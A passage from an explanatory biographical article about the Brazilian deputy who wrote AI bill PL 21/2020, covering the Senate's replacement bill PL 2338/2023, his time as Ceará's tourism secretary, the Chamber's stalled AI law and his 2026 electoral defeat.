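He also used the title abroad. The OECD profile, written for a meeting of the organisation's Global Parliamentary Network, lists him as president of the front. It also lists him as a member of the Chamber's board, so it was probably written between November 2021 and early 2023, when that board's term ended. The network lets legislators from different countries compare policies and has no power over national law. The profile is evidence that he took part in at least one meeting, but it doesn't record what he said there.

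### The commission of jurists

PL 21/2020 reached the Senate on 3 February 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a single text to replace PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills. The commission began work on 30 March and had 120 days to finish. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur.

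Bismarck attended the first meeting. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva told the members that Brazil had already got past its hesitation over whether to regulate AI, and he credited Bismarck's bill and others from the Chamber. This was partly courtesy to a guest, but it also fairly described the commission's task, which was to decide what kind of AI law Brazil should have. The Chamber's text was only one of the jurists' starting points.

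Several of them were already considering stricter rules. Cueva pointed to the European Union's plan to regulate some uses more heavily, such as subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and certain kinds of biometric identification. Mendes mentioned job applicants whom software had treated unfairly because of biased historical data, and people detained after facial recognition systems misidentified them.

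Danilo Doneda, who had helped write Brazil's data protection law, warned his colleagues not to treat AI as a simple continuation of that law and the *Marco Civil da Internet*. He said the concepts and legal tools for those two subjects were more settled when Congress took them up. His warning is relevant to PL 21/2020 because Bismarck's text had borrowed much of its structure from those two laws.

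The jurists delivered their draft in December 2022, months after the original deadline, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an essay on the AI bills then in the Senate, describes it as signed by Pacheco but reflecting the jurists' views. In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the bill together with PL 21/2020 and the other AI bills.

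### What he told the senators

By 24 April 2024 the committee had ten AI bills to consider. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, was about to read a preliminary report, and the chair invited Bismarck to speak first, as the author of PL 21/2020. The transcript is in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

Bismarck repeated Pacheco's remark that AI was the most important subject in the world, not only in Brazil. He wanted Brazilian universities, scientists and companies to develop the technology themselves, and he wanted the big international technology companies to have enough legal certainty to invest in Brazil. He expected a new industrial revolution, which he thought would be "a very beautiful moment". He asked for rules that put human beings first and could serve as an example to other countries.

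These were the aims of his 2020 bill, but he did not say whether PL 2338/2023 would achieve them. He did not defend his own bill against it or comment on risk classes, fines or a regulator. Pontes, by then a senator, was more specific, arguing that parts of the law, such as the protection of individuals, could stay the same for a decade, but that experts would have to keep reassessing risk because a change in the technology could make a low-risk use high-risk.

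Bismarck was giving a short greeting before the main business, so his silence on the details doesn't show that he accepted them. He didn't discuss generative AI, elections, jobs or severe AI risk in this speech or in his reported remarks at the front's launch, so neither is evidence of his views on them.

### How PL 21/2020 ended

The Senate passed PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024 and declared PL 21/2020 moot (*prejudicado*) because the two bills covered the same subject. Senators did not vote PL 21/2020 down on its merits, although Digital Policy Alert lists it as rejected. The *Parecer* (2024) of the Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil, the report from Gomes's office, had listed PL 21/2020 first among the bills under review.

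By passing its own bill, PL 2338/2023, instead of amending PL 21/2020, the Senate also gained the last word on the text. If senators had amended PL 21/2020, it would have gone back to the Chamber, where deputies could have refused the changes and sent their own 2021 text to the president. The Chamber is now the reviewing house. Deputies can rewrite the Senate's bill, but their changes must go back to the senators, who can refuse them. The 2021 text can return only if someone introduces it again or the Chamber copies parts of it into the Senate's bill.

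The two bills differ most in how they treat risk. The Senate's version bans some uses, including social scoring by public bodies, and requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The Chamber's text had no bans and no right to human review. A woman refused a loan because of mistaken identity would have a clear way to challenge the decision under the Senate's bill if the bank's system counted as high-risk.

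The second difference is enforcement. Under PL 2338/2023, the national data protection authority would coordinate the work of the sector regulators, and companies would face fines of up to 50 million reais per violation or 2% of turnover. The fines address FGV and IRIS's complaint that the earlier texts lacked penalties. They would also make mistakes more costly for companies, which supporters of the 2021 version feared would discourage investment.

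The bills also take opposite approaches to copyright. The Chamber's text had an exception for training data, while the Senate's bill would let copyright owners refuse to let their works be used for training and would require commercial developers to pay for the works they use.

### Ceará's tourism secretary

By April 2025 Bismarck was secretary of tourism in the state government of Elmano de Freitas, of the Workers' Party (PT). The official gazette still listed him, as "Bismark", in that post in July (Governo do Ceará, *Lei nº 19.378*, 2025). In April 2026 an acting secretary represented the department in an agreement with the federal government (Ministério do Turismo, *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica nº 04/2026*, 2026).

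The exact dates he took up and left the post are unclear. Electoral law requires a state secretary who wants to run for Congress to leave office at least six months before the election, so Bismarck had to leave by 4 April 2026.

Tourism had been one of his priorities in Congress, and the department gave him a budget and staff to pursue it. At a trade fair in September 2025, Ceará announced that the number of Argentine visitors had risen by 277% in two years. According to the travel trade outlet Panrotas, the secretary called this a direct result of the state's promotion policy. Some of the growth came before he took office, since two years earlier he was still in Brasília coordinating the Ceará caucus. Many more Argentines were also visiting Brazil as a whole, because a strong peso had made the trip cheaper. The state's promotion may well have helped, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

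The following month he was among the people honoured at Brazil Travel Market, a trade fair in Fortaleza that expected 5,000 professionals, according to Panrotas. He was the host state's tourism secretary, so the award is better evidence of good relations with the industry than of results.

### The Chamber's work without him

Under Brazil's constitution, a federal deputy who becomes a state secretary keeps his seat but goes on leave, and an alternate takes his place. The deputy cannot vote or sit on committees while on leave. Some secretaries resign for a few days to take part in an important vote and are then reappointed.

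His time in the state government overlapped with the Chamber's main round of hearings on PL 2338/2023. The special committee on the bill scheduled them for June to September 2025, starting with the definition of AI and models of regulation, according to its *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). The organisers promised balanced panels with a range of views. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) examines who took part and what themes emerged. Bismarck probably had no formal role in the hearings.

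Luísa Canziani, who had rewritten Bismarck's bill as its rapporteur and still advocated the Chamber's 2021 approach, was now president of the special committee. The committee's rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba for the Progressistas (PP).

Canziani wanted legal certainty without rules that would make innovation unworkable, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*. She also ruled out using the bill to regulate digital platforms, an issue that deeply divided Congress. Her priorities had changed little since 2021, but they made a quick agreement between the two houses less likely. At the Senate meeting in April 2024, Orlando Silva, a deputy from the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) who worked on AI, had hoped the Chamber would unite behind a text negotiated with the senators before the Senate voted.

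In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also made progress conditional on talks with the Senate. This was sensible, since senators could undo any changes they had not agreed to.

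By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, which left companies without a general AI law but subject to the electoral court's immediate campaign rules, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote in November.

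Senado Notícias also reported that members of Congress had meanwhile introduced narrower bills. One would allow the use of AI to monitor men who have attacked women, and another would set rules for AI in the public sector.

### A new party and a lost seat

Bismarck left the PDT for the PV in 2026, during the 30-day window in which deputies can change party without risking their seats. The window closes six months before a general election. He was one of 104 members of Congress who switched, according to DIAP's *104 parlamentares mudam de partido na janela partidária de 2026* (2026).

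At least three other PDT deputies from Ceará left at the same time. Idilvan Alencar and Robério Monteiro joined the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB), and Mauro Filho joined União Brasil. The PV belongs to a party federation with the PT and PCdoB, so Bismarck's move put him on the same list as candidates from the governor's party. The move was consistent with his year in the state government, but his reasons for choosing the PV are unclear.

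Parties registered 292 candidates for Ceará's 22 seats, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Quatro deputados federais cearenses não retornam aos cargos na Câmara em 2027* (2026). Bismarck was one of the six sitting deputies who lost on 4 October.

Leaving the PDT was not obviously a mistake, since the party won no seats in Ceará and André Figueiredo, who had stayed, lost his. Of those who left, Monteiro and Alencar won with the PSB, and Mauro Filho lost with União Brasil.

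Bismarck's federation won three seats, all of which went to PT candidates. Fernando Santana received 129,248 votes, Raimundo Martins 115,424 and Luisa Cela 93,321, according to Diário do Nordeste. The newspaper's lists do not include Bismarck's total, but under the open-list system he must have finished behind Cela. José Airton, a sitting PT deputy, lost on the same list.

The number of votes needed varied widely from one list to another:

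| List | Seats won | Votes of the last candidate elected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSB | 4 | 125,161 |
| PT, PV and PCdoB | 3 | 93,321 |
| PRD and Solidariedade | 2 | 57,192 |
| Liberal Party | 4 | 56,068 |

If Bismarck had followed Alencar and Monteiro into the PSB, he would still have had too few votes for its fourth seat, unless his votes had helped the party win a fifth. On the two lists at the bottom of the table, a candidate could win with far fewer votes than Cela received. Bismarck might therefore have won a seat on one of those lists, depending on his exact total and whether his voters would have followed him to a different party.

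His plans after his term ends on 31 January 2027 are unclear. Congress's ordinary session ends on 22 December, so he can vote on PL 2338/2023 only if the Chamber takes it up by then or meets in an extraordinary session in January.
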